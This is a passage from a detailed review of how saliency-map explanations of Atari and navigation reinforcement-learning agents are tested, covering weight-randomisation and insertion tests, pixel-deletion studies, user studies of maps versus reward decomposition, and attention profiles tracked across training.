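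Planted features are difficult to use with ordinary reinforcement learning. Huber and colleagues note that there is no fixed dataset to edit, and that it is unclear how an artificial feature should affect an agent's long-term decisions. The hint-pixel agents avoided both problems because they imitated an expert instead of learning from reward, but this also makes them less like the agents researchers usually want to explain.

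Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment. They propose testing explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. Their two Atari emulators exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games. The emulators also supply gradients, so a researcher can compute which program bytes or joystick positions affect a pixel and compare the result with the program itself. So far they have demonstrated this only with examples. A method that works on the console could also still fail on an agent, because the console is not a trained network.

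### Five methods on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both the weight test and the insertion test to agents. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Space Invaders, which DQN plays very well, and on Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, which it plays badly. They then compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 situations from each game:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a square of one colour across the screen and measures the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action.
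- Noise sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, with its squared score over all actions.
- SARFA scores what supports the chosen action and can use black or blurred circles.
- RISE covers the screen with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the visible patches, and the weights of that model are the scores.

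The weight test randomised the network's layers from the output downwards and used three measures to compare the maps from before and after. Most of the methods depended on the weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods in earlier tests. LIME scored high on the similarity measure that compares edges, but this is probably harmless, because all LIME maps of a frame use the same patches and so share the same outlines.

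Noise sensitivity clearly failed, since its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles did not help, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion sensitivity does, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

Huber and colleagues attribute the failure to the sum over all actions, and a short calculation supports them. Let Δh be the change that a blurred patch causes in the last hidden layer. If the output weights are random, with mean 0 and variance σ², the squared score for n actions is on average

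½ × n × σ² × |Δh|²

The map then shows how strongly each patch disturbs the hidden layer. The trained map is likely to look similar, because a patch that barely disturbs the hidden layer cannot change any output much. The change in a single output, however, also depends on the direction of Δh relative to the weights for that action. The version that Beylier and colleagues use would fail this stage completely, because it measures the change in the hidden layer itself.

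The failure matters because the output layer turns a shared description of the screen into different Q-values for different actions. A map that barely depends on this layer can show what the network responds to, but it is poor evidence of why the agent went left rather than right. The score behind the original maps by Greydanus and colleagues contains the same sum, but those maps explain A3C agents, for which the problem may be larger or smaller.

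### What the insertion test found

For the insertion test, the researchers hid the whole screen and revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. They left out the deletion test because it too closely resembles how perturbation methods produce their maps. They hid pixels with either black or random values and tracked either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage, here the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. This gives four versions of the test.

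The settings of each method had a large effect, so the researchers first tried 4,918 combinations and kept the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map. Even so, no method did well on all four versions. Outside Breakout, these were the strongest:

| Output tracked | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Occlusion with black squares | Occlusion with grey squares |
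| Advantage | SARFA with black circles | SARFA with blurred circles |

In Space Invaders, grey occlusion narrowly beat SARFA in the bottom right cell. The wrong fill hurt performance. With the settings chosen in advance, which used black for both occlusion and SARFA, random maps beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the hidden pixels were random. RISE came closest to an all-round method but was considerably worse than the best specialised choice. In Breakout, LIME won most of the comparisons, although the results there varied the most.

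Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a method based on whether they want to explain the agent's choice of action or its estimate of the situation, and on which kind of alteration is meaningful in the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score digits, while all the other methods often did. The score helps to predict future reward, but a player does not need it to choose a direction. A black fill is meaningful in this game because it removes objects from the screen, and the map then shows which objects' presence mattered.

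### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

The insertion test tracks an output for one situation at a time. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) instead measured how removing pixels affected play in Breakout. At every step, the program computed a map, painted the highest-ranked pixels black and gave the altered frames to the agent, until the episode ended. Helmboldt then looked for the smallest percentage of pixels whose removal cut the score to 5 per cent of its normal level.

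The study used two DQN agents with the same architecture. The stronger one, which received a signal in training whenever it lost a life, scored 380 points, and the weaker one scored 38.

| Method | Pixels removed, weaker agent | Pixels removed, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb patches | 2.0% | 4.6% |
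| LIME, Quickshift patches | Not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

("Not reached" means that the score stayed above the threshold up to 10 per cent.)

Removing only about 35 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, those LRP ranked highest, was enough to ruin the stronger agent's play, because LRP marked the ball in every frame. SmoothGrad mostly marked the empty area below the bricks. Helmboldt suggests that SmoothGrad's added noise put bright specks there, which the network then responded to. But because the test replaced removed pixels with black, it could not have shown that the empty area mattered even if it did.

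RISE marked a block of bricks on the right of the wall. Hiding those bricks made the agent's play collapse, even though the ball and the paddle stayed visible. Helmboldt concludes that gradient-based and perturbation maps can mark different sets of pixels that both matter, and recommends using LRP and RISE together.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for the bricks is weaker than for the ball. A black hole in an otherwise complete wall may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, or may resemble a tunnel. The result shows that the agent needs the wall to look normal, but not that it normally uses those bricks to choose its actions. Comparisons with equally large blocks elsewhere in the wall and with a random ranking would help. Each percentage also comes from a single episode, and the results fluctuate widely. With some pixels removed, the weaker agent scored twice as much as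 usual.

Helmboldt's ranking also differs from that of Huber and colleagues, who found LIME the strongest method in Breakout. In Helmboldt's study, LIME generally did worse than LRP and RISE. The two studies used different agents and measured different things, so neither ranking reliably shows which method will work best for a new agent.

### Tests on navigation agents

There are still few benchmarks designed for agents. *XRL-Bench* (2024) combines trained agents, explanation methods and evaluation scores in one package, but most of its agents receive tables of numbers instead of images. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026), Sun, Xing and colleagues tested eight vision-language-action models that follow instructions such as "move towards the black chair". Their dataset has 7,228 samples, each with an instruction, camera images and an outline of the landmark named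 in the instruction.

The first check was whether the models' maps concentrated on the landmark more often when the model chose an acceptable action. Only two of 60 comparisons supported this. The result also depended on the type of map. For one model, Uni-NaVid, the relationship was positive with gradient maps and negative with attention maps.

They then replaced the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image and, separately, did the same to a region of identical shape elsewhere. This control separates the importance of the landmark from the general effect of damaging the image. All 23 model configurations responded when the whole image went blank, but only six responded more to the loss of the landmark than to the loss of the control region.

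Finally, Sun and colleagues tested whether samples with more attribution on the landmark also showed a larger extra effect when the landmark was edited out. The rank correlations were all positive but tiny, between 0.016 and 0.182, with a median of 0.047. This may be partly because most of the models hardly used the landmarks, which left little effect to predict. The edit can also leave the outline of the chair visible. Still, high attribution on a chair in one of these maps is almost no evidence that hiding the chair would change the model's action.

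### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute much of this disagreement to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline or the fill, and ask researchers to report these choices with every map.

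The researcher should therefore first make sure that the maps explain the same output and use comparable fills, then randomise the weights and discard any method whose maps barely change. Averaging the remaining maps would hide their disagreement, which may be informative. As with different fills, a claim is safest when it rests on a region that stands out in all of them. A region that only one method marks is a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by changing the state of the game.

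Where a score has to decide, it should match the claim that the researcher wants to make. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight existing measures and find that they differ mainly in what they take the map to claim. Four of them cover most of what people say about agents:

| Claim | Check | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the marked region | Hide the region (comprehensiveness) | The output falls a lot |
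| The marked region is enough for the output | Show only the region (sufficiency) | The output falls little |
| The rest of the screen hardly matters | Alter everything else (prediction gap on unimportant features) | The output changes little |
| The scores predict the size of each effect | Compare predicted and actual changes (infidelity) | The squared error is small |

The claim that a Pong agent ignores its opponent, for example, belongs in the third row. If hiding the ball made the agent's output collapse, that would show that the ball matters, but not whether the opponent does too.

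## What experts and lay viewers conclude from maps

Even when a map passes every check, a person still has to work out from it what the agent is doing. The best-known interpretations come from Greydanus and colleagues, who trained their agents for 40 million frames, recorded saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes, and noted the strategies and features that stood out. The videos contain 12,000 maps (a policy map and a value map for each frame), and the paper illustrates each interpretation with one or two frames. Watching videos this way is good for finding ideas, but the researchers did not count how many of the other frames fit each interpretation.

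### Strategies of strong agents

In Pong, the maps marked the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and only the ball after an unreturnable kill shot. Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the ball's low score that the agent had memorised a routine, which was possible because the game is deterministic. But an agent that tracked the ball and kept its path in memory could produce much the same map. If the ball suddenly changed course, an agent following a memorised routine would miss it, while one tracking the ball would adjust.

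They explained the shift after the kill shot by noting that neither paddle can affect the result any more. This makes sense for the value, which now depends only on whether the ball gets past the opponent. But it does not explain why the policy should depend on the ball, since no action makes a difference. Training does little to shape the policy in such frames, so its logits may respond to features irrelevant to the agent's strategy.

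The conclusion that the agent had overfitted to its opponent goes furthest beyond what the maps show. The agent had played only that opponent, and maps of those games cannot show how it would play against a different one. Testing the conclusion requires games against an altered opponent.

The interpretation that the Space Invaders agent aims at individual aliens has better support. The researchers could not tell from watching it play whether it sprayed shots at dense groups or picked out single targets. The policy map then highlighted one alien before the agent fired, and the value map highlighted the same alien as it fired. The agent could have contradicted the interpretation by shooting at something else. But the paper shows this pattern for only one alien. A researcher could measure how well the interpretation holds by counting how often the agent next hits the alien with the highest saliency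 score, and comparing that with how often it hits another alien nearby.

Both maps also tended to mark the area just above the ship. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agent may use this area to judge whether it has cover or a clear line of fire. But bullets also pass through this area, so the maps may show only that the agent responds to them.

In Breakout, the researchers expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, but the value map was nearly blank. Twenty frames later, it was concentrated on the far left of the wall. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves its "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Because the saliency score squares each change, such shifts look more sudden than they are. If blurring the left side of the wall changes the value estimate by 0.1 in one frame and by 0.3 a little later, the score rises ninefold. A plot of the unsquared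 change would show whether the agent really switches modes.

Atrey and colleagues, who later tested the tunnelling claim experimentally, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective.

### Faults of weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues also looked at three games in which their agents never reached human level.

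| Game | What the policy map marked | What it did not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Corridors that Pac-Man had emptied | The ghosts and Pac-Man |
| Frostbite | The goal at the top of the screen | The platform the agent had to jump to next |
| Enduro | The distant mountains | A rival car that the agent had to avoid |

The map for Ms. Pac-Man suggested that the agent was ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward for being caught by one and found that it is zero. A person knows at once that being caught is bad, but the agent gets no penalty to learn this from. Anyone can check the reward in the game itself, so the finding would hold even if the map were wrong.

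It is less certain that the missing penalty caused the poor play. When a ghost catches the agent, it also loses the points it could have earned afterwards, so it already has an indirect, delayed reason to avoid ghosts. Retraining the agent with a penalty would test the explanation. For a study of human viewers, Huber, Weitz and André (2021) trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent that lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They judged that this agent, like the two they trained without the penalty, relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. They used a different training algorithm and a different kind of map, so the two results are hard to compare, but a penalty does not seem to guarantee that a map will highlight distant ghosts.

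Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the Enduro agent used the mountains to navigate. The agent may instead have depended on the horizon below them, as Wang and colleagues' Enduro agent seemed to do. A blurred patch is wide enough to cover both. Greydanus and colleagues also write that such distractions prevent the agents from playing well. To support that, they would have to hide the mountains and see whether the agent drives better, worse or the same.

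The researchers also interpreted unmarked objects differently for strong and weak agents. They concluded that the Pong agent, whose map did not mark the ball, had mastered a predictable game, and that the Ms. Pac-Man agent, whose map did not mark the ghosts, had missed something essential. Both conclusions may be right, but the difference between them comes from the agents' scores and the researchers' knowledge of the games. A viewer who did not know how well an agent played could not have told from the map whether an unmarked object indicated a strength or a fault.

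### A survey of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues then tested whether maps help non-experts. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. One had learned to rely on hint pixels that showed an expert's best move, and the other had learned from the game itself. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, watched the same videos again with saliency maps, and answered again.

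| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% (15 students) | 25.8% (8 students) |
| The agent that relied on the game | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18 students) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 students) | 16.1% (5 students) |

The share of students who chose the sounder agent rose by more than 22 percentage points, or seven students. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on how many students switched in each direction, which the paper does not report. If seven switched to the sounder agent and none switched away, the probability of a difference at least this large if the maps had no effect (the p-value) would be only 0.016. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the net gain would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.07.

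The survey also had no control group. Every student saw the plain videos first and the maps second, so some may have changed their answers because they watched the agents twice, or because the researchers added something to the picture and asked the same question again. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how many people change their answers without seeing the maps.

The students' comments suggest that the maps made a difference. They generally said they had switched because one agent looked mainly at "the green dots". The researchers also asked what each agent primarily used to make its decisions. For the hint-reading agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball before they saw the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards. For the other agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent, probably because its maps also marked the paddle and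 the bricks.

The survey is encouraging evidence that a map can expose a fault that is invisible in play. It also tested about the easiest case possible, because the hint pixels are not part of the game and a viewer can find them suspicious without knowing anything about neural networks. The survey did not ask the students to predict what either agent would do next.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

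Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) did ask for predictions in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. The article compares saliency maps with a method called reward decomposition, and is the full account of the experiment first reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

Reward decomposition splits each Q-value by type of reward. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type c, and the total is their sum:

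Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart then shows the parts. Suppose that attacking a large fort has bars of +60 for damaging an enemy, +40 for destroying it and −30 for later harm to friends, which add up to 70. Attacking a small fort has bars of +30, +50 and −5, which add up to 75. The bars show that the agent attacks the small fort because attacking the large one would lead to more harm to friends. A saliency map would show which objects influenced these numbers but not the trade-off between them.

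The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects, and at each decision point it had to attack one of them. The researchers recruited 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course on AI. The students were assigned at random, by session, to four groups of about 30, which saw maps, bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decision points, the participants predicted which object the agent would attack and explained why. They then saw its choice, along with any maps or bars their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of four basic facts about the agent, with small additions and deductions for details.

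The group that saw both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, participants who saw bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference for maps was weaker and not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.086). The scoring may have favoured participants who saw bars, though, because a quarter of a full score came from saying that the agent tries to maximise its points, which the bars display directly.

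The descriptions also differed in content. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent had an exaggerated expectation of harming its own side, a flaw it had picked up from random moves during training. Half of the participants saw bars, so all eight would come from that half by chance only once in 256 cases. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. The researchers count this as a strength of the maps, but a split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

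None of the explanations consistently improved participants' predictions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group got better with practice. The group with maps alone was the most accurate at five of the 14 decision points. At three others, the group with no explanation did best and the group with both kinds of explanation did worst. At one of these three, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both kinds tried to weigh the agent's own health, friend or enemy status and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

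Too much information probably explains part of this. The full display had 24 bars, each with five maps, and participants in that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times in the other three groups together. Participants who saw bars also reported a significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps. The full-display group could see more maps than the group with maps alone, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of combining two explanations from that of showing more maps.

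Participants saw each explanation after making their prediction, so the experiment tested whether maps of past decisions help people predict new ones. The maps did not help. This test is harder and more useful than having people predict an action with its map in view. The researchers also described a saliency map to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to understand but wrongly suggests that the agent looks at one thing at a time.

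### Maps added to summaries of play

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so researchers must also choose which moments to explain. In a study separate from Huber's benchmark of five map methods, Huber, Weitz and André tested whether choosing the moments or adding maps helps viewers more.

They selected moments with an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for situations where the agent's choice matters a great deal. The importance of a situation is the gap between the two highest Q-values:

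I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

A situation's importance is the difference between the Q-values of the two best actions, so values of 12 and 7 give an importance of 5, while 12 and 11.9 give only 0.1. An earlier version subtracted the lowest Q-value instead, but Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which overlap, and an action that the agent rarely tries can have an arbitrarily low Q-value. The algorithm ranks the situations in 10,000 recorded steps by importance and keeps five, skipping any that are too similar to those it has already picked. The video shows ten steps before and after each one.

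The 133 participants, recruited online, watched videos of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had the normal reward, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught. Each participant saw either the selected moments or five random ones, with or without saliency maps. The maps came from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that marks smaller areas than the usual rule, and they appeared as a green overlay on the video.

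Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf, with a small payment for each correct answer. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do.

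| Video | Average object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, selecting the moments raised the object score (p = 0.008) and the share of correct comparisons, which went from little better than guessing to 70 per cent (p = 0.014). Adding maps to the selected moments changed almost nothing. Adding them to random moments may have helped people choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but the object score fell by half. The researchers tested that score only for improvement, which gave p = 0.965. A test for harm would have given about 0.04, so the maps may have misled people about which objects mattered.

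The maps helped somewhat more with written descriptions. With selected moments, the average score for describing the agents' strategies rose from 1.50 to 2.13 when participants saw maps (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people who wrote that the agent concentrated on the area around Pac-Man. The scoring counted that as correct, but the green overlay also showed it, so part of the gain may come from viewers simply describing the overlay.

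Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications in the strategy task mentioned the green areas, and even fewer did in the comparisons. Some participants said the overlay was hard to see or took time to learn. The researchers knew that saliency spread over the screen meant an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some viewers in pilot studies thought such an agent must be good because it seemed to be considering more information.

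People who know AI may read maps better. Nineteen participants had taken a course on AI or did research on it. In the comparisons, those who saw maps with selected moments averaged 2.5 correct answers out of three, while those who saw only the selected moments averaged 1.6. This is weak evidence because each group had only four or five experts, but it is consistent with the idea that maps work better as a tool for developers than as an explanation for users.

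Flaws in the maps may also explain the result. When Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights, they found that the maps depended too little on its last layers and were therefore largely unaffected by which action the agent chose. A viewer could not have learned from them why Pac-Man turned left rather than right. The study tested people with one kind of map in a fast video, so a better map or a still picture might help more.

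*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes two follow-up studies that combined selected moments with reward bars. In the thesis *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) compared the results of three user studies and concluded that explanations built into the agent, such as reward bars, outperformed those added after training, such as saliency maps, and that interactive displays worked better than videos. Because these were separate studies, differences in tasks and participants may partly explain these results.

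### Prediction, trust and confidence

Iyer and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a map helps people predict an agent's next move. They showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before a crucial turn. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames, and both groups predicted where Pac-Man would go. In one clip, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected a left turn to eat a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group expected Pac-Man to continue down towards the pellets. The maps seem to have changed people's predictions for this clip, but these percentages do not show whether either group was more accurate.

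In another task, participants had to decide whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. This suggests that people can learn to read these maps, and that the participants who used maps for prediction were still beginners.

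SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but perhaps only by hinting at the winning move. The evidence so far shows that maps can help people spot an obvious fault in an agent and may help them describe what it relies on, but not that maps help them predict what it will do.

There is equally little evidence that maps merely make people more confident. Huber and colleagues found no notable difference in confidence, rated on a seven-point scale, between participants who saw maps and those who did not. Since most of these participants hardly used the maps, the result is weak evidence about people who rely on them. Anderson and colleagues left out confidence ratings for lack of time, and the survey of 31 students did not report any.

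Many user studies ask people how much they trust or understand a system without checking whether they are right. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at 60 pairs of images and maps from image classifiers. They rated whether each map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with causal graphs, participants gave an average rating of 4.00 out of 5 to the statement that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. This rating measures how predictable the agents seemed to participants, who could still have predicted badly.

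A high trust rating can even be a sign that a map has failed. A good map of the Breakout agent that read the hint pixels should lower viewers' trust in that agent, so the map would do poorly in a study that counts higher trust as success. The comparison task that Huber and colleagues used avoids this problem because participants score only if they trust the better agent.

Other recent studies measure accuracy and trust separately, though mostly for explanations other than maps. In *ReShap*, participants work out the agent's action from a readable version of its policy and, in a separate task, rate their trust in the agent after watching it play. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or none, with separate hypotheses about whether those given explanations would recognise the causes of failures, be more satisfied,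 trust the agent more and find the task less demanding. The saliency-based method in *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) was not evaluated with people, although its developers plan to compare its maps with human judgement.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) argues that predicting the next action is too narrow a test, because training maximises reward over a whole episode. In its experiment, 100 participants used explanations to identify the goals of Pac-Man agents trained with different reward functions. Saliency maps may do badly on such a test. In the study by Huber and colleagues, maps did not help viewers tell the agents' goals apart, and the researchers suspect that the agents paid little direct attention to the objects they were trained to seek. An agent can collect power pills by following a route it has learned, and a map will then highlight Pac-Man's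 position, not the pills.

To distinguish better prediction from greater confidence, an experiment would need to measure both on the same questions. Suppose two groups each predict 60 per cent of an agent's moves correctly. If one group is 60 per cent sure on average and the other is 80 per cent sure, the second is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The experiment would also need a placebo group that sees maps computed from a network with random weights. If this group became as confident as the viewers who saw the real maps, that confidence would not depend on what the agent had learned.

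## Averaging maps over many frames and across training

The person interpreting a saliency map usually also picks the frame, and a striking frame may not be typical. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, compared copies of their agents saved ten million training frames apart, but they chose the frames and described the changes by eye. An attention profile instead measures the share of saliency that falls on each named object, averaged over many frames, and researchers can recompute it at every stage of training.

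### How to compute a profile

1. List the objects, and mark which pixels belong to each one in every frame of a test set.
2. Compute a map for each frame and add up the saliency on each object.
3. Divide each sum by the total for all the listed objects, then average these shares over the frames.
4. Repeat with the same frames for each checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights saved during training.

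Here is an invented example for a Breakout agent, with two frames and two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Ball | Paddle | Bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, frame 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Early, frame 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Early profile** | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Late, frame 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Late, frame 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Late profile** | 55% | 25% | 20% |

Using the same frames matters because agents reach new situations as they improve. If each checkpoint played its own game, the bricks' share might fall just because the better agent had cleared most of the wall. But frames from a skilled game may be unlike anything an early checkpoint has encountered.

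Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so an object's share can fall while its saliency stays the same. For example, if the ball's raw score stays at 6 and the paddle's at 2 while the bricks' score rises from 2 to 12, the ball's share drops from 60 to 30 per cent.

Large objects also receive more total saliency than small ones. Suppose a ball of 4 pixels gets 20 per cent of the saliency and a wall of 1,000 pixels gets 60 per cent. The wall has three times the ball's share, but each pixel of the ball has about 83 times as much saliency as each pixel of the wall. Which object "dominates" therefore depends on whether the researcher corrects for size.

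### Tunnels and human gaze

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* tracked three objects in Breakout with LRP maps. The researchers trained six DQN agents, saved 200 checkpoints of each, and tested them all on the same frames from a fully trained agent's game. Their score corrects for size:

r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

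A score of 1 means that the object gets no more relevance than an average patch of the same size. The ball's score rose first, before the agents could play even moderately well, and the paddle's followed a few checkpoints later. The researchers defined the tunnel as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. Its score began to rise after 40 to 50 checkpoints and levelled off around the 80th. A smaller network learned to follow the ball but missed about one return in four, and its tunnel score never rose.

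These curves show when the tunnel began to matter to the agents' estimates, but they don't show that the agents planned to dig one. The curves also depend on the map method. When the researchers repeated the measurement with gradient maps, the tunnel got no weight in any agent.

An average can also hide different strategies. A ball share of 50 per cent could mean that the ball gets half the saliency in every frame, or all of it in half the frames. The same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis to separate such cases. It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones so that a person can inspect each group.

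Guo and colleagues compared saliency maps of PPO agents with human gaze on 100 fixed frames from each of six games. To predict where a person would look, they trained a network on eye-tracking recordings of expert players, who had played almost frame by frame. The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before the agents were trained to 0.320 afterwards. The untrained agents' correlation was already more than half the final figure, probably because conspicuous objects disturb even a random network.

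During training, the similarity between the agents' maps and human gaze correlated with the game score at 0.813 on average. Many things that rise during training would correlate with the score, so Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with two control models. Similarity to a map of motion correlated with the score at 0.404, and similarity to a map of conspicuous colours and edges correlated at −0.258. Human gaze thus seems to reflect something about what the agents learn, but the result does not show that more human-like maps cause better play.

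The comparison may be more useful for diagnosing mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less similar to human gaze just before the agent lost a life than at other times, and in one such frame the agent's map did not mark an enemy that the gaze model marked. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more similar to gaze than usual just before the agent lost a life. One map marked the ghost that the agent then ran into, which suggests the agent had detected the danger but chose the wrong action. But gaze is an imperfect standard, because people can remember an object without looking at it.

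Guo and colleagues also found that the discount factor changes the maps. Breakout agents with γ = 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while those with γ = 0.9999 depended on the display of remaining lives. A difference between two agents' maps may therefore come from a single training setting.

### Four algorithms in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues used attention profiles to compare training algorithms, rewards and tasks. They apply LRP twice. One pass finds the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90 per cent of the relevance for the output. A second pass makes a separate input map for each of these neurons. The score of object o is

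h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Rₖₒ(x)

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k in frame x, and Rₖₒ(x) is the sum of that neuron's map over the object's pixels. If one neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and half its map on the ball, and another has 0.3 and a tenth of its map there, the ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33.

Each test set has 50 frames in which all the listed objects are present and none overlap. This makes the labels unambiguous but excludes moments such as the ball touching the paddle. Varying the number of frames from 5 to 200 changed the scores but not the overall pattern. Collecting new frames at each checkpoint produced similar final profiles.

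The Atari comparison used ten agents trained with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. All the agents had the same network architecture apart from the output layer. In Breakout, the profiles developed similarly at first. Before the agents' scores improved noticeably, the bricks and the score display lost saliency while the ball and paddle gained it.

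The bricks' share later climbed back to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. Skill does not explain the difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400, while DQN scored about 200.

To find out whether the difference affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play ten episodes. They measured the relative change in score:

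Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score

A fall from 400 to 20, for example, gives Δr = −0.95. During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning these agents scored almost nothing, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, a region with a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm's score fell measurably.

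The profiles correctly showed which agents would fail, but not what those agents use the bricks for. Some of the gap between 60 and 20 per cent may come from the type of output, because a Q-value, unlike a policy, has to reflect how many points are left in the wall.

An experiment in the revised study by Beylier and colleagues (2026) helps to test this. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample repeatedly, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. The researchers trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and one million steps. The bricks' share was about 25 per cent with small buffers and rose to about 60 per cent with large ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks than similarly skilled agents with larger buffers, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Since all these agents output Q-values, the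 type of output cannot be the whole explanation. With only three agents per setting, the size of the effect is uncertain.

Profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The statistic R is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different ones, and 1 if the groups separate completely. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings used. However, each algorithm had its own settings, including a discount factor of 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for A2C, so the differences can't be attributed to the learning rules alone.

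### Two balls with different rewards

Beylier and colleagues then built three versions of Pong to test how reward affects the profile. In all three, the first ball scores as in normal Pong. One version has only that ball, and another adds a second ball that earns no points. In the "dual" version, the second ball passes through the opponent, and the agent gains a point for hitting it and loses one for missing it.

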